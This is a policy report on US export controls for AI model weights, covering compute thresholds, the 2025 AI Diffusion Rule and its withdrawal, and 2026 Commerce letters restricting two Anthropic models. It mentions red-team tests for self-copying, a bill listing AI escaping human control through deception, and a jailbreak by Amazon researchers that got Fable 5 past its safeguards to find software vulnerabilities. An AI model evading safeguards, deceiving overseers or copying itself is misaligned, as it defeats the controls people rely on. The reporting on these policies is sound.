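| Commerce might choose a lower threshold and combine it with the type of training data or the model's possible uses | One unnamed source |
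| BIS was looking at options for regulating exports of open-source language models, before asking industry for its views | Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, on record in December 2023 |
| Officials were having a hard time keeping up with the growth in AI's use and exploitation | Brian Holmes of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, on record in March 2024 |

Commerce declined to comment, and the unnamed sources stressed that it was far from finishing a proposal. The one Commerce official quoted by name was discussing open models, while the unnamed sources described a control on closed ones. Reuters did not explain the difference. BIS may have changed its mind or been pursuing both. NTIA, another part of Commerce, ran a separate inquiry into open-weight models that year. Closed weights were the easier target legally, because published software is generally outside the EAR.

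The sources were right about the main features. In January 2025 BIS adopted a control on closed weights that used the executive order's threshold, as Nextgov's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products* (2025) reported. But in May 2024 officials still had several decisions to make, and each option had serious drawbacks.

### Counting the operations used in training

The executive order drew its line at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, meaning the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. For an ordinary language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

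training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter for each token.

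Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is just over the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A model with half as many parameters trained on the same text uses about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and needs no licence. Training that smaller model on twice as much text would put it over the threshold.

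This kind of threshold is easy to apply. Developers have to plan their computing in advance, so they know before training starts whether they will need a licence. Officials can check a developer's figure against the number of chips it used and how long it used them. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 30 days would take about 39,000 chips running at full speed, if each performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A project that size is hard to hide from the company that owns the data centre, and few developers can afford one.

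The threshold also had the political advantage of restricting no existing product, so developers could still sell every leading model to almost anyone. The research group Epoch AI, whose estimates Reuters used, estimated that no model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> by May 2024, although Google's Gemini Ultra was close.

The number of operations used to train a model does not directly measure what the model can do, which is what officials care about. The executive order accounted for this problem in biology by setting a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. This was a thousand times lower than the general threshold, because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

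General-purpose models can also achieve a lot with relatively little computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. The formula counts only the parameters in use, so it gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training in reasoning, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. The estimate leaves out that further training and any failed experiments, but these are unlikely to make up a thirtyfold difference.

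A developer can also improve a finished model cheaply by training it further on specialised data or letting it reason for longer before it answers. The computation used to answer questions does not count towards the threshold because it is not training.

Raising the threshold over time creates another problem, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after better models appear. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in January 2025 that the threshold for closed models would rise automatically as the frontier advanced, Nextgov reported. This makes sense if the aim is to protect America's lead, since there is little point in restricting a model that competitors can already match.

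Tim Fist, an AI policy expert at the think tank CNAS, told Reuters that the threshold was "a good temporary measure" until researchers could measure capabilities and risks better. That seems right if officials use it to decide which models to examine. If it were the only test for a licence, it would miss small but dangerous models.

### Testing the model or judging its use

An alternative is to restrict a model when tests show it can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help. This would address the government's concern much more directly, and it would cover dangerous small models as well as large ones.

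Test results depend on how hard the testers try, and a model that fails at a task today may succeed after someone gives it better tools or a little more training. Developers would have to do much of the testing themselves, even though they could lose foreign customers if the tests showed a model was dangerous. They also could not test a model's final abilities before training it, so they would not know in advance whether they could sell it abroad. Officials could reduce some of these problems by doing their own tests, but they would need expert staff and access to models before release.

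A control based on intended use has a different weakness, because a customer can use the same general-purpose model to write both advertisements and malicious software. If the customer has its own copy of the weights, the developer may never find out about the malicious use. Controls on use are therefore more practical for hosted models, whose providers can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts.

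The unnamed source who described a lower threshold to Reuters suggested combining these methods. Commerce would look at how much computing a model had used and at its training data or possible uses, such as designing proteins for a biological weapon. This would catch more of the dangerous specialised models, but exporters would lose the certainty of a single number. Fist expected officials to struggle with the criteria for closed models in any case, and noted that China was probably only about two years behind the United States.

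### Four countries or the whole world

A control on only four countries would have let American companies keep selling to nearly all their foreign customers. It would also have caused less friction with allies, who had no comparable controls. BIS would have had fewer license applications to review.

But a company in a fifth country could receive the weights lawfully and pass on a copy. That reexport would need a licence, but BIS would struggle to detect it. A Chinese company could also hold the weights at a foreign subsidiary, unless the rule covered companies by where they were headquartered. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials ask about the recipient's owners and security before a file left the United States. The 2020 imagery control had worked this way, with only Canada exempt, but it affected far fewer exporters than a control on leading AI models would.

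A four-country list would have been difficult if BIS had used its special power over emerging technologies under ECRA. That power comes with a mandatory licence requirement for embargoed countries, which include Belarus and Venezuela. BIS could have avoided the requirement by relying on its general authority.

### Weights or hosted access

Controlling weights would have restricted something that companies rarely sold. Most foreign users of leading American models reached them over the internet, even in China, where OpenAI did not officially offer its services. VOA Learning English's *US Plans to Limit American-made AI Models in China* describes how Chinese companies and engineers hid their location with virtual private networks and built products on OpenAI's models. In Hong Kong, where OpenAI also restricted access, companies could use Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology.

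In principle, a control on hosted access would have reached these users. It would also have required every provider to identify its users, though users could easily hide their identities through private networks. OpenAI was already closing Chinese accounts voluntarily, and in December 2023 it suspended the account of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. A legal requirement would have given other providers a stronger reason to do the same.

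BIS would also have had to depart from the reasoning in its letters on cloud services that a user who receives only results receives no software. When BIS was considering access to advanced chips, the software trade group BSA had urged it to stand by those letters. BSA accepted that more controls might be justified for organisations on the Entity List and military users, if BIS named them.

The argument for controlling weights first was that a thief or buyer who obtains them has the model permanently, whereas a provider can cut off someone who uses the model through an account. A control on weights would therefore have prevented the least reversible kind of loss, even if it did nothing about everyday use.

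Neither version would have covered open-weight models, on which much Chinese development relied. In March 2024, according to VOA Learning English, Chinese government media reported that a leading Beijing laboratory believed most Chinese models were built on Llama, which Meta publishes openly. Josep Bori, an analyst quoted by Verdict, therefore doubted that controlling only closed models would achieve much. His objection was strongest for models with a close open-weight substitute, and weaker where the best closed models had capabilities that open ones lacked, because those capabilities could still be worth protecting.

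### Private letters or a public rule

BIS could have sent an "is-informed" letter to each of the few companies able to train models above the threshold. In September 2024 it estimated that between zero and 15 companies had models or computing clusters above its proposed reporting thresholds. The letters could have named particular models, so BIS would not have needed a general definition that might soon become outdated. BIS did much the same for chips later in 2024, when the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped sending certain advanced chips to Chinese customers after a letter from Commerce, the Taipei Times reported.

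But the number of companies would have grown. A new developer, or anyone who already had a copy of the weights, could have crossed the same line without knowing the government was concerned. Competitors would also have had no way to check whether BIS was treating them equally. These are strong reasons to prefer a public rule for a lasting policy.

BIS then had to decide whether to take comments before or after the rule became binding. Taking them first would have helped officials define something new that developers understood far better than they did. It would also have satisfied ECRA's requirement for emerging technologies. But a proposed rule would have warned companies and foreign buyers, who might then have transferred weights before the rule took effect.

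Consultation had also been slow. More than five years after the 2018 notice, BIS still had no control on general-purpose AI models, whereas the imagery rule had taken effect the day BIS published it. In January 2025 BIS chose to issue a binding rule before consulting the public, but gave companies a year to comply and allowed 120 days for comments, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025).

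### The ENFORCE Act

On the day Reuters published its story, four House members from both parties introduced a bill to give BIS clearer powers. The *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), or ENFORCE Act, would have added "covered artificial intelligence systems" to ECRA. Its definition of an AI system expressly included model weights.

The sponsors defined the systems to be covered by capability instead of computing power. The bill covered a system that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security and foreign policy, or that someone could foreseeably modify to do so. It gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A developer could not avoid the definition by adding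 safeguards for ordinary users. The bill also covered a system that was similar to others in which dangerous abilities had appeared unexpectedly.

This broad definition would have applied as soon as the bill became law. Commerce would then have had a year to write a more precise one, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and could have included technical factors such as computing.

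The bill's other changes were at least as important. It would have let BIS require Americans anywhere in the world to get a licence for activities that support a covered system, including "the performance of services". ECRA's definition of items leaves out services, so this would have given BIS a much firmer basis for controlling hosted access. The bill would also have ended the emergency-powers law's protection for informational materials where the material was controlled under the relevant part of ECRA, making it harder for a developer to argue that its weights were protected information.

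Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the bill's main sponsor, said that BIS "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems", according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. WTTL's *AI Export Control Legislation Proposed* noted that the bill would have allowed BIS to control these exports without requiring it to do so.

McCaul's statement was more convincing about services than about weights. BIS already had authority over software and technology, and relied on it to control weights in January 2025. Still, a company challenging a control could point out that the chairman of the responsible committee had thought the law unclear. The government could answer that Congress often clarifies powers an agency already has.

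The committee approved the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act by 43 votes to 3 on May 22, 2024. The American Institute of Physics' tracker shows no later action on the bill. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, so the question of authority remained open.

### The reporting proposal of September 2024

BIS needed to know who was training the largest models and how well they protected the weights, whichever trigger it chose for controls. On September 11, 2024, it proposed that developers report this regularly (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal was separate from the EAR and would not have required any licences. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that support national defence, and argued that the military would need safe and reliable AI models.

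A company or person in the United States would have had to notify BIS every quarter of two kinds of activity, including any planned for the next six months:

- a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- the purchase, development or possession of a computing cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, with very fast connections between its machines.

A cluster at that limit could in theory perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under 12 days. Foreign branches of American companies would also have had to report. A separate survey was to cover models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold.

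After each notification, BIS would have sent the developer questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would have covered the training, who owned and possessed the weights, the physical and computer security around them, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. BIS mentioned tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, or copy itself. A company that stopped the work requiring notification would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

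BIS had already sent a one-off survey to developers in January 2024. It estimated that the regular reports would take the new respondents a combined 5,000 hours or so a year, a small burden for what it called "well-resourced technology companies". A leak was the more serious risk for them, since the answers would have described their most valuable files and the defences around them. BIS promised to keep the information confidential under the Defense Production Act and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

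The proposal sensibly used the amount of computing power as a reason to ask further questions about what a model could do. But a developer that stayed just below the computing threshold would have had nothing to report, however dangerous its model. BIS also did not say whether a developer had to add up several smaller training runs on the same model. It planned to update the thresholds as the technology advanced.

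Comments on the proposed reporting rule closed on October 11, 2024. The October 2023 executive order had told the Commerce Department to collect the reports, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Defense Production Act still allows the government to require such information, but officials would have to choose to use it for a new programme.

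## The January 2025 control on model weights and its withdrawal

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the first US export control on general-purpose AI models. It was part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published on January 15, 2025. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, and required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models to any country.

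BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 15, 2026 to meet certain security standards. The year-long grace period that Axios reported applied only to those standards. On May 13, two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### What the entry covered

BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public or easy to reverse-engineer, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Someone who holds the weights can also remove a developer's safeguards more easily. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains one copy and then has permanent access to the model's full abilities. It also hoped to give officials and developers time to study each generation of models before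 the weights spread abroad.

The entry covered a model's "parameters", meaning any values learned in training, if training had used 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. Later training such as fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. BIS admitted that the amount of computing was only a proxy for what a model can do and promised to consider better measures. It did not control models below the threshold because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

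Published weights were also exempt. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. Independent researchers, for example, use open models to study safety, and small companies build translation tools on them. The exemption meant that a developer needed a licence to give its weights privately to a hospital in Brazil, but not to post them online for everyone, including the Chinese army. But few companies would give away a model that cost so much to train.

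A company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result to itself has a closed model, so BIS had to decide how much extra training to allow without a licence. It set the limit at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of the computing needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. For example, if the best open model took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the limit would be 2.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A company that added 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could then export its model without a licence, even though the model was above the general threshold, but a company that added 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> would need one.

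BIS also wanted the threshold to rise as open models improved, so it excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. Companies could work this out themselves, rely on a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask BIS for a ruling.

BIS described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the exclusion itself compared the amount of computing used rather than how powerful the models were. An open model that performs very well after relatively little training, such as DeepSeek's R1, therefore does not raise the threshold, because the amount of computing needed to match it is far below 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer whose closed model used more computing than the threshold but performed worse than R1 would have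 needed a licence, even though anyone could download the better model.

### Models trained abroad, and foreign customers at home

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights trained abroad on controlled chips, so a developer could not avoid the control by training its model outside the United States. A laboratory in Paris that trained a large enough model on such chips would have needed permission from BIS to give the weights to an Indian company.

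BIS would have had trouble enforcing this part of the rule. A transfer from Paris to Bangalore involves no American company and crosses no American border, so BIS would have depended on the laboratory to apply for a license, or on someone to report the transfer. The rule would not have covered a model trained entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction, though BIS found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology.

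BIS warned cloud providers in the United States that helping to train a controlled model for a company headquartered outside a list of favoured countries was a "red flag", even when the customer was an American subsidiary. The finished weights might easily go to the parent company abroad. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export them, and either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that ignored the risk could have been liable for helping with an illegal export.

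### Who needed a licence

The favoured list contained the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in these places could receive controlled weights without a licence, under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, if their ultimate parent company was also from a listed place. They could store the weights in most of the world, but not in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China, and the storage site had to meet BIS's security standards.

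BIS also avoided most of the problems that a control on weights could have caused for developers with foreign staff. The licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies from the favoured countries. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American laboratory could therefore have kept working with the weights.

Law firms disagreed on whether every licence application faced a "presumption of denial", which means that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it. BIS caused the confusion by writing in the rule's preamble that it would apply the presumption to "every license application" for these weights, and a page later that it would presume approval for the favoured countries. The preamble only explains the rule, and the binding text, section 742.6(b)(14), applied the presumption of denial to end users whose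 headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the favoured countries.

So not every application faced a presumption of denial, and the recipient's headquarters mattered more than its location. But the binding text omitted the presumption of approval that BIS had described for the favoured countries. The rule showed other signs of haste. Its preamble cited the wrong paragraph for the policy on weights, and its provision on foreign-trained models referred to the policy on chips.

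### How to store the weights

The security standards were in an annex that BIS had written for large data centres. A site had to meet the US government's requirements for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server core could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response time. The operator could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services. People who had worked for Chinese companies needed extra vetting.

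Other requirements were specific to AI. The operator had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how quickly data could leave them through any connection. Any connection fast enough for someone to copy the weights within six months could offer only a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for asking the model questions.

For a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the six-month limit works out as:

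2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 1.58 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

That limit is slower than almost any home internet connection. A chat service sending text to about a thousand people at once would reach the limit, so a popular model would have needed the narrow interface. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the limit to a quarter, because a thief would have less to copy.

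These standards were demanding and probably the most useful part of the control, since a licence requirement does not stop theft. But they were conditions of the licence exception for sending weights abroad, so an American developer that kept its weights at home did not have to meet any of them unless it had applied for the special data-centre status described below. A foreign intelligence service could have attacked the less protected copy in the United States instead.

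### One developer, three countries

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and wants to keep copies in Britain, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and China to serve customers there faster. Assume that both compliance dates have passed, that BIS is enforcing the rule, and that the operator of each data centre counts as the recipient of the weights.

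| Data centre | Headquarters of the operator | What the rule required |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | United States or Britain | No licence, if the site met the security standards |
| Britain | UAE | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| UAE | United States or Britain | No licence, if the site met the security standards |
| UAE | UAE | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| China | China | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
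| China | United States | A licence, with no presumption in the binding text |

In Britain, the developer could have used its own data centre or a British company's without applying to BIS. It would still have had to meet the security standards there, although BIS had described them in the preamble as protection for weights in riskier places. In the UAE, the outcome depended on who operated the data centre. An American cloud company could have held the weights in Abu Dhabi on the same terms as in London, but an Emirati company would probably have been refused a licence.

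No exception was available in China. The presumption of denial clearly covered Chinese operators, but it depended on where a company was headquartered, so the binding text did not apply it to an American company's data centre in China. BIS would almost certainly have refused a licence anyway, since keeping such models out of China was one of its main aims.

The developer could also have taken the simpler option of keeping its weights in London and serving users in Dubai over the internet, though the service might have been slightly slower. BIS placed no new restrictions on this kind of use because it wanted foreign customers to benefit from advanced models without receiving the weights.

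### Why the control needed limits on chips

Controlling weights would have achieved little if foreign companies could buy enough chips to train equally good models. The rule therefore limited most countries outside the favoured list to 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) each from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Small orders did not count toward the limit. Companies that passed a security review, known as validated end users, could install more. For those approved in a single country, BIS set the limits about 12 months behind the computing power it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

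The limits on chips in turn relied on the definition of controlled weights to specify which training runs BIS wanted to prevent. Chip buyers in the favoured countries had to promise not to rent their machines to outside companies for training a model covered by 4E091. Validated companies could not train such a model outside the favoured countries, although they could fine-tune an existing one within limits.

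### Objections and support

BIS held a public briefing on the day it published the rule, when the text was already final. When the comment period closed in May, the official docket listed 67 comments, compared with nearly 250 on the 2018 notice about emerging technologies. Much of the argument took place in public statements and private lobbying instead.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued that the rule would hold back innovation and weaken America's lead, because foreign buyers would turn to other suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the government had rushed out such a large change days before a new president took office, without properly consulting the industry. Microsoft supported security standards for data centres but wanted the government to drop the quantity limits on friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland. The European Commission complained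 that the rule divided the European Union, since only ten of its 27 members were on the favoured list.

Anthropic was the most prominent AI developer to defend the rule. In April 2025 it urged the new administration to keep the framework, with changes. It wanted the administration to let countries with good security obtain more chips through agreements with Washington, to lower the limit on purchases without a licence, and to spend more on enforcement. Officials from the outgoing administration argued that a worldwide requirement was necessary because Chinese companies were already buying chips through subsidiaries in other countries.

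Nearly all of this criticism concerned chips. The prediction that customers would go elsewhere is much less convincing for weights, because American developers rarely sold the weights of their best models to anyone. The diplomatic objection applied to both chips and weights, since BIS used the same list of countries for each. An Emirati or Polish company could reasonably object that it faced a presumption of denial however good its security was, while an American company could store the same weights in the same city.

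### The decision not to enforce

The Trump administration sided with the critics. On May 13, 2025, Commerce said the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", as Kharon (2025), a company that researches sanctions and export risks, reported. The department told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised to repeal it formally and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

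At the same time, BIS issued three guidance documents, which the law firm Akin (2025) described as an effort to strengthen controls on AI chips overseas. In the first, BIS warned companies about the legal risks of using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series. In the second, it listed signs that a buyer might be passing American chips on to China. In the third, a policy statement about training AI models, it explained that a company might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if the company knew that the provider would train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

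Kharon saw the guidance as a narrower policy, aimed mainly at China, that relied on companies to investigate hidden Chinese ownership and check what customers told them. None of the documents put a new licence requirement on weights. A developer that wanted to give a frontier model to an Emirati company therefore no longer had to expect to be refused a licence, unless some other restriction applied to the recipient or its plans.

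### From limiting exports to promoting them

In July 2025, President Trump ordered Commerce to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under the order, groups of companies could propose complete packages for foreign customers, including chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care. Commerce would choose among the proposals. The winners could receive government support such as loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help, but they still had to comply with export controls.

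The two administrations disagreed about how to keep America's lead. The Diffusion Rule was meant to restrict the most advanced models and large training clusters to trusted parties. The new programme is meant to get other countries to build on American technology before Chinese companies can offer them an alternative. For models, the practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because a package could include a model on servers run by an American company, which the 2025 rule would have allowed in most of the world.

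### Eighteen months on the books

BIS had stopped enforcing the rule but took a year and a half to repeal it. It sent a replacement, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The official agenda described a plan to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and create a simpler system for exporting American AI securely. BIS withdrew the draft on March 13, as the same site reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It then planned to finish the repeal by the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), but missed that deadline.

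Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged how Commerce abandoned the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, in November 2025 she asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May press release was itself a rule. If it was, Commerce should have submitted it to Congress, which has a special procedure for overturning new rules.

Commerce replied that it had only announced the start of a longer process and explained how it would use its enforcement staff. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO accepted this argument for the planned repeal, which Commerce had not yet carried out, but rejected it for the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. That decision was complete, applied to everyone and removed duties that companies would otherwise have had, including the duty to obtain authorisation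 for exporting weights. GAO also confirmed that the rule remained legally in effect.

The ruling did not lead BIS to enforce the control, but it showed the legal risk to exporters. A developer that sent controlled weights to an Emirati company without a licence in June 2025 would have broken a rule that was still in force, relying on a press release that a later administration might not honour. Pillsbury noted that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

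In 2023 BIS required a licence for advanced chips going to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Diffusion Rule removed the most powerful chips from that provision because its new worldwide licence requirement would cover them. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement without completing the rule's repeal, it became unclear whether those chips needed a licence at all. BIS did not confirm until May 31, 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

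### The deletion of 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the entry for model weights on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, called this a formal repeal. That is nearly right, but BIS kept the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide reach over foreign-made chips and, as Morrison Foerster points out, an exception for chip manufacturers. BIS did not mention model weights in its press release about the new rule.

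The licence requirement had formally bound exporters for 18 months, but BIS gave up enforcing it before anyone had to comply. The later deadline for the security standards also passed without effect. The control therefore provides no evidence about whether licences can slow the spread of advanced models, or how many applications BIS would have received. It may have led some developers to review where they stored their weights, but they had commercial reasons to do that anyway.

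The control established that BIS considers model weights a technology it can regulate under ECRA. Commerce abandoned the rule because it thought the policy was harmful, and did not say it lacked the authority to issue it. No court has examined whether it has that authority. Weights that are subject to the EAR but have no control-list entry of their own normally fall into a residual category, EAR99, and need a licence only for certain destinations, users and uses.

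## The June 2026 letters to Anthropic and the review of models before release

On June 12, 2026, five months before BIS deleted the entry for model weights, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that put a much stricter control on two of its models. He withdrew the control 18 days later. The January 2025 rule had left foreign customers free to use American models over the internet. Mayer Brown read the June letter to mean that giving a foreign person such access was an export that needed a licence.

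### The executive order of June 2

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the government's concern to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a striking ability to find and exploit software flaws. The White House drafted an executive order in response, but President Trump rejected it on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, says his former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. On June 2 Trump signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

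Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that joined would be able to:

- ask whether a model it was still developing counted as covered;
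- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- choose those partners together with the government.

Trump gave Commerce only a consulting role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and gave BIS no role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, if officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

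The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials therefore can't use the order as the basis for a licensing system, but another clause preserves the powers they already had. Ten days later, Commerce used its existing powers under ECRA to act against a model.

### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received its approval, according to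 Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model to any country or to any foreign person, including those in the United States. He made no exception for allied countries or Anthropic's staff. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick also explained how to apply for a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

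Commerce based the letter on the EAR's provision about military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and on its power under ECRA to set interim controls on emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the letter.

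Lutnick named the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but did not explain why officials saw it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained about the missing explanation and announced that it was switching off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

### How the controls ended

Talks began almost at once. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took part. Lutnick also held regular calls with the company. On June 26 he sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex. The annex listed more than 100, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A third letter followed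 on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1.

| Letter | What needed a licence | Who was exempt | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Any export, reexport or transfer of either model, including access for foreign persons in the United States | Nobody | In force until further notice |
| June 26 | The same, apart from the exemptions for Mythos 5 | For Mythos 5 only: the organisations in the annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees | Lutnick could change the list or the scope of the control at any time |
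| June 30 | Nothing | Everyone | Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity; Commerce could reimpose the control |

The June 26 letter let Anthropic's foreign engineers work with Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported. On paper, for four days, a Canadian engineer could use Mythos 5 but needed a licence for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. The most likely explanation is that officials were thinking about customers, because they could name the organisations that would get Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was for everyone.

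*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the three commitments that Lutnick gave as his reasons for lifting the control. The control had applied to two products, but the commitment about protocols covered models that Anthropic had not yet built. Anthropic separately offered designated officials early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with computing power for government research and quick warnings about serious flaws.

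Anthropic also changed Fable 5's safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. The company trained a new classifier that it said stopped the bypass behind the dispute in more than 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests, which Anthropic passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which change or promise had persuaded officials.

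Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government about access for its other American and foreign partners, though by then none of them needed a licence. According to Semafor, officials had earlier worried that one Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

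### What had gone wrong with Fable 5

The government and Anthropic agree that the dispute started when researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the matter to the White House. The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was and how well Anthropic responded.

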